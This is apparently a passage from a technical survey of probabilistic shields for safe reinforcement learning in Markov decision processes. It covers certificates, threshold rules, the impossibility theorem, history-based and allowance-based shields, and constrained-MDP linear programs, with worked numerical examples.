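Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by storing each number as a fraction of whole numbers. It also settles cases where the risk equals the limit, which bounds alone may not. But the fractions can become very long. When value iteration runs with fractions at the crossing, the denominator is 100 after one step, 10,000 after two steps and 10⁸⁰ after 40 steps, and even then the answer is not exact.

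Rational search, the exact version of value iteration, avoids this problem by guessing a simple fraction close to a floating-point result and checking whether the fraction solves the Bellman equation exactly. At the crossing, it would find 1/11 near 0.0909. Exact policy iteration gets 1/11 directly from a linear equation. It solved 50 of the 80 benchmarks, twice as many as rational search, but only 27 without splitting the model into groups of states.

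### Certificates

An algorithm that has been proven sound can still return wrong results if its implementation has bugs. In the 2026 comparison, mcsta returned 2 incorrect results with optimistic value iteration, 12 with interval iteration and 13 with sound value iteration. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute these errors at least partly to mistakes in the code that collapses end components.

A certificate is a table of numbers that a much simpler program can check, so users need not trust the solver. To check an upper bound on risk, the program applies the Bellman step from optimistic value iteration and confirms that no value rises. Suppose the table has 0.092 at the crossing, 0 at the goal and 1 at the crash. At the crossing, the step gives 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.092 = 0.09188, which is below 0.092, so 0.092 is a proven upper bound. A table with 0.085 at the crossing fails because the step raises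 that value to 0.08565. The check takes one multiplication per transition, so exact arithmetic is practical even when computing the table that way would take too long.

A lower bound needs more information. The Bellman step must not lower any value in the table, and the table must contain 0 in every zero-risk state. Without the second condition, 1/11 would pass the test at the crossing with "wait", although the true risk is 0. To show that a state has positive risk, the solver can record the round in which the graph search deleted it. The checker then confirms that every action in that state can lead to a bad state or to one deleted earlier.

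In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues developed certificates for all finite MDPs and extended Storm to produce them with little extra computation. They proved the method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then built a certificate checker and verified its correctness too. They used the checker to certify the reference results of the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, which supplied most of the instances in the 2026 comparison.

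A shield can use certified upper bounds for states to compute an upper bound on Q_min(s,a) for every action, by averaging the bounds of the next states, weighted by their probabilities. Choosing the action with the lowest such bound in each state gives a fallback policy. The certified bounds still pass the Bellman check when the minimum is replaced by the chosen action, so this policy's risk is at most the certified bound in every state.

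## Choosing the allowed actions state by state

Once a program has computed Q_min(s,a) for every state and action, the designer has to decide how much risk to accept. The simplest shields apply the same test in every state. Its result depends only on the risks of the actions available there, not on how the agent got there or what it will do next.

### Four rules

| Rule | An action a is allowed in s if | At the crossing, rushing is allowed if |
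|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit λ | Q_min(s,a) ≤ λ | λ is at least 0.1 |
| Relative threshold δ | δ · Q_min(s,a) ≤ V_min(s) | δ is at most 10/11, about 0.909 |
| Additive margin κ | Q_min(s,a) ≤ V_min(s) + κ | κ is at least 1/110, about 0.009 |
| Only the safest actions | Q_min(s,a) = V_min(s) | never |

Jansen and colleagues introduced the relative threshold, and shields that use it are called delta-shields. They allow an action if it is at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest action in the same state, where δ is between 0 and 1. Raising δ makes the shield stricter, from allowing every action at δ = 0 to allowing only the safest actions at δ = 1.

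With δ = 0.95, the left side of the test for rushing at the crossing is 0.095. This is above V_min(A), which is about 0.0909, so the shield blocks rushing. With δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.09, so the shield allows rushing.

The same rules work with a step limit if Q_h and V_h replace Q_min and V_min, but the designer has to reconsider the threshold. Over 20 steps, creeping has a risk of only 0.082, so δ = 0.9 blocks rushing, but from 40 steps onwards the same δ allows it. A longer horizon can therefore add actions to the allowed set under a relative threshold, but never under an absolute limit.

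When an agent chooses at random, Heck and colleagues apply the test to the average risk of its choice. With δ = 0.95, the shield at the crossing then lets the agent rush with probability up to about 0.53, although it would block an agent that was certain to rush.

### One table for every threshold

These rules are popular because the shield only has to look up stored risks and compare them with the threshold. For a million states with four actions each, the table of risks takes 32 megabytes at 8 bytes per risk. In tests by Heck and colleagues, computing V_min took less than a second for every model, including the largest, which had about 87,000 states. Their relative and additive shields answered between 2,200 and 3,000 queries per second, counting the time spent simulating the environment.

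The designer can change the threshold δ at any time without recomputing the risks. Jansen and colleagues use this to relax a shield that is too restrictive. If the agent stops making progress on its task, they lower δ slightly, which may allow more actions, and restore the old value as soon as progress resumes. They also suggest varying δ between states according to how much risk is unavoidable in each.

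Such changes are possible because a relative threshold never blocks the safest action. Jansen and colleagues prove that the shield therefore leaves the lowest achievable risk in every state unchanged. The stored risks stay correct whatever the shield blocks in other states, so a program can also compute the shield for each state separately. The same is true of the additive rule, because it never blocks the safest action either.

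Testing actions against a relative threshold requires an upper bound on each action's risk and a lower bound on the unavoidable risk, V_min(s), because overestimating V_min(s) would make the test too lenient.

### Comparing safety probabilities instead of risks

Some papers apply the relative threshold to the probability of staying safe. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, allow an action if

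1 − Q_min(s,a) ≥ δ · (1 − V_min(s)),

with both probabilities computed for a fixed number of steps. This looks like a change of notation, but it produces a very different shield. At the crossing without a step limit, rushing is safe with probability 0.9 and creeping with probability 0.909, so this rule allows rushing for every δ up to 0.99. With δ = 0.95, the rule based on risk blocks rushing and the rule based on safety allows it.

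Rearranging the inequality gives Q_min(s,a) ≤ V_min(s) + (1 − δ)(1 − V_min(s)). The rule therefore adds a margin to the unavoidable risk, and this margin shrinks as that risk grows. The next table gives the highest risk an allowed action can have.

| Lowest risk in the state | Relative to risk, δ = 0.95 | Relative to safety, δ = 0.95 | Additive, κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
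| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.060 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.145 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.526 | 0.525 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.905 | 0.95 |

The risk-based rule is strict where the agent could be very safe and lenient where it is already in danger. Anyone who copies a value of δ from a paper has to check which version of the rule the paper uses. The numbers are easy to confuse. Cano Córdoba, who also compares safety probabilities, gives an example with δ = 0.5 and a lowest risk of 10 per cent. He writes that an action with a 20 per cent chance of avoiding the bad states would pass, but his formula requires a chance of at least 45 per cent.

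### When no action is safe enough

Cano Córdoba argues that an absolute limit is suitably strict in critical states. Suppose the best action in some state has a safety probability of 0.75. An absolute limit of 0.6 blocks every action with a safety probability below 0.6, but a relative limit of 0.6 allows actions with a probability as low as 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

An absolute limit can leave the agent with no allowed actions, as a limit of 0.05 does at the crossing. Even if the agent starts in a state with acceptable actions, a chance transition can take it to one that has none. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) choose a relative threshold because it always leaves at least one action.

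A designer who prefers an absolute limit can add a fallback rule for states where no action meets the limit. The simplest rule, which Cano Córdoba recommends, allows only the safest actions. Brorholt and colleagues use a more permissive fallback, which allows every action whose risk is within κ of the lowest. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of fallback in practice, although its formal definitions assume that every state has an action within the limit.

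If κ is large, this combination can allow more actions when the risk rises slightly. Take the crossing with a limit of 0.05 and κ = 0.05. Over six steps, only creeping meets the limit, so the shield allows nothing else. Over seven steps, the risk of creeping is 0.051, which exceeds the limit, so the shield uses the fallback. The fallback allows rushing as well, because its risk of 0.1 is within 0.05 of 0.051. With κ = 0.01, the fallback would allow only creeping.

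### Relative thresholds in zero-risk states

A relative threshold on risk fails in a different way in states where the agent can avoid all risk. If V_min(s) is 0, the test becomes δ · Q_min(s,a) ≤ 0, which only zero-risk actions pass for any positive δ. At the crossing with the action "wait", a shield with δ = 0.001 therefore allows the same actions as one with δ = 1, and the agent never crosses.

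An agent that starts in a zero-risk state therefore never leaves the zero-risk set, so it never reaches a state where δ matters. Heck and colleagues observed this in their experiments. In every model they tested, some policy could avoid all risk from the initial state, and the relative shield behaved like a shield for absolute safety whatever the value of δ.

An additive margin avoids this problem. With "wait" available, creeping has a risk of 0.01, so a margin of 0.02 allows waiting and creeping but not rushing. The agent can now cross, but the shield also lets it creep at every step until it arrives or crashes, which has a total risk of 0.091, more than four times the margin.

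### How risks accumulate

The gap between 0.01 and 0.091 arises because Q_min is calculated for the safest later choices, which the shield doesn't enforce. In the next state, the shield applies the same test again, and the agent may take another questionable action.

Heck and colleagues show this with a model that has three states in a row. In s0, a careful action always leads to s1, while a risky action fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to s1. In s1, the agent has the same kind of choice, with s2 as the next state. In s2, it has no choice and fails with probability 0.1.

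The lowest risk is 0.1 in all three states. In both s0 and s1, the risky action has

Q_min = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

A shield with an absolute limit of 0.2 allows it in both places. The total risk depends on how often the agent takes it:

| Choice in s0 | Choice in s1 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0.1 |
| risky | careful | 0.19 |
| careful | risky | 0.19 |
| risky | risky | 0.271 |

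The shield never allows an action with a computed risk above 0.2, yet the agent can fail with probability 0.271. Lowering the limit below 0.19 prevents this but blocks the risky action in both states, even though taking it once would be acceptable. Relative and additive thresholds have the same problem, because the risk values in s0 and s1 are identical and any single threshold treats the two states alike. To let the agent take the risky action in either state but not both, the shield must base what it allows in s1 on what the agent did in s0. Brorholt and colleagues say that their shield ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable.

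A longer chain makes the error larger. If ten states like s0 come before the last state, the risky action still has a computed risk of 0.19 in each of the ten, but an agent that always takes it fails with probability 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 0.69.

If the agent can return to the same state, the total risk can reach 1. Cano Córdoba constructs such a case. It arises, for example, if action b fails with probability 0.01 and otherwise ends the run safely, while action a fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the agent to the same state. If the agent takes a once and then b, it stays safe with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, which is exactly 0.9 times the best safety probability, 0.99. A shield that compares safety probabilities with δ = 0.9 therefore allows a. An agent that takes a every time is certain to fail eventually, even though taking b immediately would have kept its risk at 0.01.

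An additive margin limits the total risk over a fixed number of decisions. Each allowed action raises the lowest achievable risk by at most κ on average, so after k decisions under the shield, followed by the safest behaviour, the total risk is at most V_min(s0) + k·κ. In the three-state model with κ = 0.09, this bound is 0.28, slightly above the true risk of 0.271. The bound is useful for short tasks, but with κ = 0.01 it reaches 1 after at most 100 decisions.

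Experiments by Heck and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. In a power management model with 797 states, an agent that pursued only reward reached a bad state with probability 0.479. The additive shield allowed all of its choices and left the risk at 0.479, even when the limit on total risk was 0.01. In a small corridor with slippery cells, the unshielded agent had a risk of 0.125. With limits of 0.05 and 0.1, the shield reduced the risk to 0 but allowed only 2 per cent of the agent's choices. With a limit of 0.2, it allowed 73.5 per cent and the risk returned to 0.125. In many of the models, the additive shield acted either like a shield for absolute safety or like no shield at all, and Heck and colleagues describe the threshold as hard to tune.

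They also prove that a relative threshold can be too permissive or too strict, for every δ and every limit on total risk strictly between 0 and 1. Take δ = 0.5 and a limit of 0.5, in models where a single decision ends the run. If the two actions have risks of 0.4 and 0.8, the shield allows the second, because half of 0.8 is 0.4, and an agent that takes it exceeds the limit. If the risks are 0.01 and 0.1, the shield blocks the second action, although the total risk could not exceed 0.1.

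### Assuming the worst afterwards

Jansen and colleagues describe a more cautious way to value actions, which assumes that the agent makes the most dangerous choices from the next step onwards. Let V_max(s) be the highest probability of reaching a bad state from s under any policy. The worst-case risk of an action is then

Q_max(s,a) = Σ P(s,a,s') · V_max(s'), with the sum over all next states s'.

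If an action's worst-case risk is at most λ, the agent's total risk from that point is at most λ, whatever it does later.

In the three-state model, the risky action in s0 has a worst-case risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, and the careful one has 0.19. With a limit of 0.2, the shield blocks the risky action in s0 and allows both actions in s1, so the limit now bounds the total risk, which is at most 0.19. However, the shield also prevents an agent from taking the risky action in s0 and the careful one in s1, which would also have a total risk of only 0.19.

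At the crossing, V_max(A) is 0.1, so creeping has a worst-case risk of 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.099. A limit of 0.095 then blocks both actions, although an agent that always creeps would stay within it. Jansen and colleagues warn that such a shield can leave the agent without any action and can be too restrictive to be useful. In many realistic models it would block almost every action. For example, a car that can steer into a wall at any moment has a worst-case risk close to 1 after every action, however carefully it is driving now.

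## Keeping the risk of a whole run below a limit

Most safety requirements apply to the whole run. For example, the probability that the agent reaches a bad state between start and finish may have to be at most 0.2. The rules in the previous section test each state separately, so they either let small risks add up beyond such a limit or block almost all actions. A shield that uses the history of the run can do better. Ideally, it would keep every agent's total risk within the limit and never interfere with an agent that would stay within the limit without the shield. For a limit of 0, the shield for absolute safety does both. Heck and colleagues proved in 2026 that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield does both.

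### The impossibility theorem

A small example is enough for the proof. Chance sends the agent to a left room or a right room, each with probability 0.5. In either room, a careful action always leads to the goal and a risky action always leads to a bad state. The limit on total risk is 0.5.

| Choice in the left room | Choice in the right room | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 |
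| risky | careful | 0.5 |
| careful | risky | 0.5 |
| risky | risky | 1 |

Suppose a shield has both properties, and an agent takes the risky action in both rooms. If the shield blocks this action in the left room, it also blocks an agent that takes the risky action only in the left room, because the history and the proposed action are the same for both agents. The second agent's total risk is 0.5, so the shield has interfered with an agent within the limit. If the shield allows the risky action in the left room, it has to block it in the right room, or the total risk would be 1. But then it also blocks an agent that takes the risky action only in the right room, which is within the limit too.

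The example works for any other limit ν if we change the probabilities of the first step. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The first step leads to each room with probability x, directly to the bad state with probability ν − x, and otherwise to the goal. Taking the risky action in one room gives a total risk of exactly ν, and taking it in both gives ν + x.

The total risk depends on what the agent would have done in the room it did not enter. The history of a single run does not contain that information, so more memory or computing power would not help. A shield has to assume something about the other branches, and the shields that Heck and colleagues propose differ mainly in this assumption.

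### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the safest choices in all other branches. It adds up how much the agent's choices on the current run have raised the risk above the minimum. If the run has passed through states s_0, ..., s_t with choices d_0, ..., d_t, the incurred risk is

Σ w_k · (Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k)), with the sum over k = 0, ..., t.

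Here w_k is the probability of the path up to s_k, given the choices made on it. If the agent chooses at random, Q_min(s_k, d_k) is the average over its possible actions. The shield allows a choice if the incurred risk, including the risk from that choice, is at most ν − V_min(s_0). Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the most dangerous choices elsewhere. It uses the worst-case risks V_max and Q_max and adds up how far the agent has stayed below them. The incurred safety is

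Σ w_k · (V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k)).

The shield allows a choice only if this sum is at least V_max(s_0) − ν. Until the sum reaches that threshold, the agent may take only the safest actions.

Both guarantees follow from adding up the same differences over the whole tree of possible runs. A policy's total risk exceeds V_min(s_0) by at least the sum of its excess risks on all branches. No excess is negative, so the sum along one run can't be larger than the sum over all branches. A policy within the limit therefore never exceeds the optimistic shield's budget, so the shield never interferes with it. By the same reasoning, the total risk lies below V_max(s_0) by at least the incurred safety on any one run. Once the incurred safety on a run is large enough, the policy is within the limit whatever it does on the other branches.

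At the original crossing with a limit of 0.095, the two shields give the same result. The optimistic budget is 0.095 − 1/11, or about 0.0041. Rushing instead of creeping adds 1/110, or about 0.0091, which exceeds the budget at the first step. After seven creeps, the agent is still at A with probability 0.89⁷, or about 0.442, so rushing then adds about 0.0040. The pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of 0.1 − 0.095 = 0.005. The first creep contributes 0.001 and each later one contributes 0.89 times the one before, so the sum reaches 0.0051 after seven creeps. Both shields therefore allow rushing from the eighth decision onwards, and the total risk stays below 0.095. A test based on the state alone could only allow rushing at every step or at none. The shields agree because the other branches end at the goal or in a crash, where the agent has no choices left.

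They disagree in the three-state model from the previous section when the agent randomises. V_min is 0.1 in all three states, and V_max is 0.271 in s0 and 0.19 in s1. The limit is 0.2, and the agent chooses between the risky and careful actions in s0 with equal probability.

| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the choice in s0 | Q_min = 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145 | Q_max = 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305 |
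| Sum after the choice | incurred risk 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045 | incurred safety 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405 |
| Condition | at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 |
| Decision | allow | block |

The optimistic shield then also allows the agent to always take the risky action in s1. A run that began with the risky action reaches s1 with probability 0.45, so taking the risky action there raises its incurred risk to 0.045 + 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0855. A run that began with the careful action reaches s1 with probability 0.5, and its incurred risk rises to 0.09. Each run stays within the budget of 0.1, but the total risk of 0.2305 exceeds the limit of 0.2.

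The pessimistic shield replaces the agent's first choice with the careful action. This gives an incurred safety of 0.081, so the shield allows the risky action in s1, and the total risk is 0.19. However, like the worst-case limit in the previous section, the shield blocks an agent that takes the risky action only in s0.

Both shields make larger errors when chance divides the runs into many branches. With 100 equally likely rooms instead of two and a limit of 0.01, the optimistic shield would allow the risky action in every room, because each room adds only 0.01 to the risk. The total risk would be 1. The pessimistic shield would block the risky action in every room, because careful behaviour in one room contributes an incurred safety of only 0.01, and the shield requires 0.99.

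### Shields built from earlier runs

In the two-room example, a shield could safely allow the risky action in one room but not both. It could also allow the action in the left room with probability up to p and in the right room with probability up to 1 − p, for any p between 0 and 1. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, because allowing any further policy would break the limit. They prove that every MDP has a saturated shield for every limit that some policy can meet. There are usually many such shields, and none of them is the best for every agent.

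The designer therefore has to decide which choices matter. The offline shield bases this decision on a log of the agent's earlier behaviour, where each entry is a history and the choice the agent made after it. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through the log in order. For each entry, it computes the highest total risk that any agent could reach if the shield also allowed this choice, and accepts the entry only if this risk is within the limit. It computes the risk with a Bellman recursion over the recorded histories, taking the maximum over the accepted choices and using V_min wherever the log has no entry.

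For the three-state model with a limit of 0.2, the log might contain these entries:

| Entry | Highest total risk if accepted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| risky in s0 | 0.19 | accept |
| risky in s1 after risky in s0 | 0.271 | reject |
| risky in s1 after careful in s0 | 0.19 | accept |

The resulting shield lets the agent take the risky action in either state but not in both, which no single threshold could achieve. In the two-room example, the order of the log entries determines where the shield allows the risky action. If the left room comes first, the shield allows the action there and blocks it in the right room. An unimportant choice early in the log can therefore use up risk that the agent needs later.

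The online shield needs no log at the start. In the first episode, it allows only the safest actions. After each episode, if the choices that the agent proposed pass the same test, the program adds them to the shield for the next episode. The shield blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but it keeps the total risk within the limit in every episode.

The program must not update the shield during an episode. Suppose it did so in the two-room example, and the agent always proposed the risky action. If the agent enters the left room, the program calculates that allowing the risky action there gives a total risk of 0.5, so it allows it. The same happens if the agent enters the right room. Each update is safe on its own, but the agent now reaches the bad state in every run.

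Long histories rarely repeat, so a log may be of little use for the next run. The memoryless shield therefore ignores the history and accepts or rejects each choice based only on the current state. It learns faster and takes less space, but it can't restrict the risky action in s1 to runs with a careful choice in s0. Each update also takes longer, because the program has to run a model checker on the MDP, which may contain cycles.

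| Shield | What it stores | Total risk within the limit | Interference with agents that are within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | incurred risk on the current run | not guaranteed | none |
| Pessimistic | incurred safety on the current run | guaranteed | frequent |
| Offline | accepted choices for recorded histories | guaranteed | depends on the log |
| Online | the same, extended after each episode | guaranteed | decreases with experience |
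| Memoryless | accepted choices for each state | guaranteed | depends on the log, and on whether the rule needs memory |

### Tests of these shields

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models: a corridor with 15 states, a power management system with 797 states, and two drone delivery tasks with 1,859 and about 87,000 states. On each model, they tested a greedy agent trained only for reward, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. They used three risk limits per model, which gave 36 combinations of model, agent and limit. In the rows below, each shield's entry gives the total risk and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

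| Model and agent | Limit | Risk without a shield | Absolute safety | Additive | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2.0% | 0; 2.0% | 0.100; 20.2% | 0; 2.0% |
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 84.8% | 0.044; 84.4% |
| Small drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 20.7% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 65.6% | 0.054; 23.9% |
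| Small drone task, random | 0.05 | 0.962 | 0; 72.2% | 0.052; 83.9% | 0; 72.2% | 0.006; 74.9% |
| Large drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.200; 74.3% | 0; 16.0% |
| Large drone task, random | 0.05 | about 1 | 0; 76.2% | 0.101; 76.4% | 0.050; 76.5% | 0; 76.2% |

The additive shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. The offline shield never did, and for the greedy agents it usually allowed far more choices than the shield for absolute safety. The online shield was only slightly more restrictive than the offline one. For instance, it allowed 53.8 per cent of the choices in the small drone task with the greedy agent and a limit of 0.2.

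The offline shield did less well in some other combinations of task and agent. In the large drone task with the greedy agent, the additive shield allowed more choices than the offline shield and also led to a lower risk, although it gave no guarantee in advance. This result shows that an offline shield can use up its allowed risk on the wrong choices. In the small drone task with the random agent, the offline shield allowed no more choices than the shield for absolute safety, probably because an agent that moves at random rarely repeats a history. The memoryless shield did better in that case.

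The optimistic and pessimistic shields performed poorly. The pessimistic shield allowed practically the same choices as the shield for absolute safety in every test, and the optimistic shield allowed almost everything in many of them. In the corridor with the random agent and a limit of 0.05, for example, the optimistic shield reduced the risk only from 0.733 to 0.731. The guarantees of both shields hold, but the shields have little practical value in models with much randomness.

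The computation was manageable. The new shields processed between 700 and 2,600 queries per second, compared with up to 3,000 for the simpler ones. The shields built from logs needed up to 432 megabytes of extra memory, while all the others needed less than 14. In most cases, the offline shield's share of allowed choices was close to its final value after 40,000 steps of recorded behaviour.

Long episodes are the main difficulty. In the small drone task, the online shield's speed fell from 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. Even then, a query took less than 4 milliseconds on average. But most of the tests used episodes of only 50 steps, so they don't show how well these shields would work for a robot that makes thousands of decisions per mission.

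### A risk allowance that the agent divides

In 2025, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had already described a shield that works without assumptions about what the agent would do in other states. The agent sets a risk allowance in advance for each possible next state, and the shield checks that these allowances fit within the risk still available.

Each state s is extended with an allowance q, the highest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent may still incur from there. At the start, q equals the limit on total risk. In each step, the agent chooses a probability d(a) for every action a and an allowance q(s') for every possible next state s'. The shield accepts the choice if two conditions hold:

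Σ_a d(a) · Σ_{s'} P(s,a,s') · q(s') ≤ q, and q(s') ≥ U(s') for every s'.

The first condition prevents the average of the next allowances from exceeding the current one. In the second condition, U(s') is an upper bound on V_min(s'), so the agent can't set a later allowance below the lowest risk it can achieve. In a bad state, U is 1, so the allowance is also 1.

In the three-state model with a limit of 0.2, the risky action in s0 fails with probability 0.1, which leaves an allowance of (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.111, for s1. The risky action in s1 needs an allowance of at least 0.19, so the agent has to be careful there. If it is careful in s0 instead, it keeps the whole allowance of 0.2 and can take the risky action in s1. If it chooses between the two actions with equal probability in s0, it keeps about 0.158 for s1, which is enough to take the risky action there with probability up to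 0.64. At that probability, its total risk reaches the limit of 0.2.

In the two-room example, the allowances for the rooms may average at most 0.5. An agent that wants to take the risky action only on the left asks for an allowance of 1 there and 0 on the right. To take it in both rooms, the agent would need an allowance of 1 in each, which the shield rejects because the average exceeds 0.5. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because the shield receives information about both rooms before the agent enters one of them. However, the agent has to learn or compute suitable allowances. A finished policy that only outputs actions can't use this shield until someone has computed its risk in every state it may reach.

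One Bellman step must also not raise any value of the upper bound U. Otherwise the agent could reach a state where no action fits within its allowance. Suppose U is 0.1 in s0, 0.12 in s1 and 0.1 in s2. These are valid upper bounds, since the true minimum is 0.1 everywhere. But an agent in s0 with an allowance of 0.1 has no action it can take, because even the careful one leads to s1, where it needs an allowance of 0.12. If a Bellman step raises no value, the safest action according to U always fits within the allowance. The upper bounds from interval iteration, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, have this property at every step, and so do the proven guesses from optimistic value iteration.

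### Safety and optimality of the allowance shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the current state and allowance keeps the total risk within the limit. They use induction on the number of steps, as for a barrier function. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in a bad state and 0 elsewhere, so it never exceeds the allowance. If the risk over k steps is at most the allowance in every next state, then the risk over k + 1 steps is at most the average of the next allowances, which is at most the current allowance. The guarantee covers every policy the agent tries during training, including the first, untrained one.

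A further theorem shows that if U equals V_min exactly, the best policy under the shield earns as much discounted reward as any policy within the limit, including policies that use the whole history. If U is only an upper bound, the best reward under the shield approaches this optimum as U approaches V_min, provided that some policy has a total risk strictly below the limit. This condition excludes cases where the limit equals the lowest achievable risk, so that any error in U would make every policy appear to exceed the limit.

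Such a policy is memoryless in the extended model, but in the original model it can depend on the past through the allowance. Later rewards count less than earlier ones, while a crash counts the same whenever it happens. The best policy may therefore have to act differently in the same state at different times, which requires this memory.

Because the allowance is a real number, the extended model has infinitely many states. The agent also has to choose an allowance for each possible successor, which makes learning harder. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues simplify the choice of actions by using only the corner points of the set of probability distributions over actions whose risk is within the allowance. Each corner point mixes at most two actions, so the agent can select a pair of actions and the program computes the proportions.

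They combined the shield with proximal policy optimization in six environments. The state numbers are for the model that the program needs in order to compute U.

| Environment | States | Limit | Steps per episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
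| Bridge crossing, versions 1 and 2 | 400 each | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| Pacman | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

In the media task, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty. A violation means using the fast download rate more than 20 times in 40 steps, so the state includes a counter. In the bomb and bridge tasks, the agent moves on a slippery grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching certain cells. The Pacman model includes the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost but not the coins, which affect only the reward.

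The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in all six environments. In the bomb and bridge tasks, it reached a reward of 1 or almost 1. It learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent in most tasks and much more slowly in the bridge tasks, where the unshielded agent ignored the lava and walked straight towards the goal.

PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization, two algorithms for learning under constraints, seemed to learn the safety constraint but earned less reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that the strict limits slowed the algorithms down, so they repeated the tests with a limit of 0.5. Constrained policy optimization then found the best policy in the media task and the simpler bomb task, although much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not find it in either task. In the other bomb task and the bridge tasks,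 neither algorithm converged within a million steps.

This comparison favours the shield, because its designer supplied the transition probabilities that matter for safety, while the other two algorithms had to learn about danger by experiencing it. The results show that such knowledge is useful, but not that the shield would be better without it. *ProSh* (2025) applies the idea without a known model by learning an estimate of the risk, called a backup critic. Its safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of this estimate, which is least certain early in training. Its theoretical results focus on environments without randomness, where the allowance does not have to be divided among several possible next states.

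### Linear programs for constrained MDPs

If the designer also knows the rewards, a linear program can directly find the best policy within the limit. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained MDP. The program's unknowns form an occupation measure, which gives how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state. In discounted problems, later visits count less.

At the crossing, let c be the expected number of creeps and r the expected number of rushes. The agent starts at A once and returns there after 89 per cent of its creeps. It makes one decision on each visit, so

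c + r = 1 + 0.89c.

The total risk is 0.01c + 0.1r. Suppose the limit is 0.095 and the designer wants the agent to finish as quickly as possible. The program then minimises c + r subject to the equation above and

0.01c + 0.1r ≤ 0.095.

The equation gives r = 1 − 0.11c, so the risk is 0.1 − 0.001c and c must be at least 5. The best solution is c = 5 and r = 0.45, with an average of 5.45 steps. Always creeping would take about 9.1 steps.

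To obtain a policy, the program divides the expected number of times the agent takes each action in a state by the total for that state, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes. At the crossing, the agent should rush with probability 0.45/5.45, or about 0.083, and creep otherwise. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes that the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomise in this way. Without randomness or memory, the agent would have to creep every time, because always rushing exceeds the limit.

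The solver also uses a second linear program, called the dual, to compute how much a small change in the limit changes the average number of steps. At the crossing, raising the limit by 0.001 saves 0.89 steps on average. A designer can use this number to decide whether the limit is worth the extra steps.

*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) uses a similar linear program for two tasks that an agent can complete in finite time. The program maximises the probability of completing one task while keeping the probability of completing the other above a threshold. If the agent completes the constrained task first, it switches to a policy that maximises the probability of completing the remaining task. The linear program only has to find the policy before the switch, and it weights each state where a switch occurs by the highest probability of success from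 that state.

A linear program produces only one policy, but a shield has to deal with many. For example, the agent at the crossing could also creep seven times and then rush, which has a total risk of 0.0949 and takes 5.51 steps on average. This policy is acceptable too, but we can't tell that from the program's solution. The occupation measure is also zero in states that the optimal policy never visits, so the formula doesn't determine which action to take if a learning agent deviates and reaches one of them.

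The program also needs the complete model with all the rewards, and the designer must solve the program again whenever the rewards change. For Pacman, that model would have to include every combination of remaining coins, which the shield's model leaves out. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add that linear programming scales poorly. But for a small, fully known model with fixed rewards, it gives the best policy exactly, without learning.

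### Permissive controllers

A permissive controller gives the agent a set of allowed actions in each state, and the total risk stays within the limit however the agent chooses from these sets. Heck and colleagues regard it as essentially the same as a memoryless shield when the agent doesn't randomise. But research on permissive controllers usually looks for the one with the best score, for example a score that subtracts a penalty for every blocked action.

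Finding the best sets is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Extending the two-room example to 50 rooms shows why. In each room, allowing the risky action adds to the total risk and blocking it incurs a penalty, and both amounts vary from room to room. The designer has to choose, from 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible selections, the rooms in which to allow the action so that the total risk stays within the limit and the total penalty is as small as possible. This is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited size.

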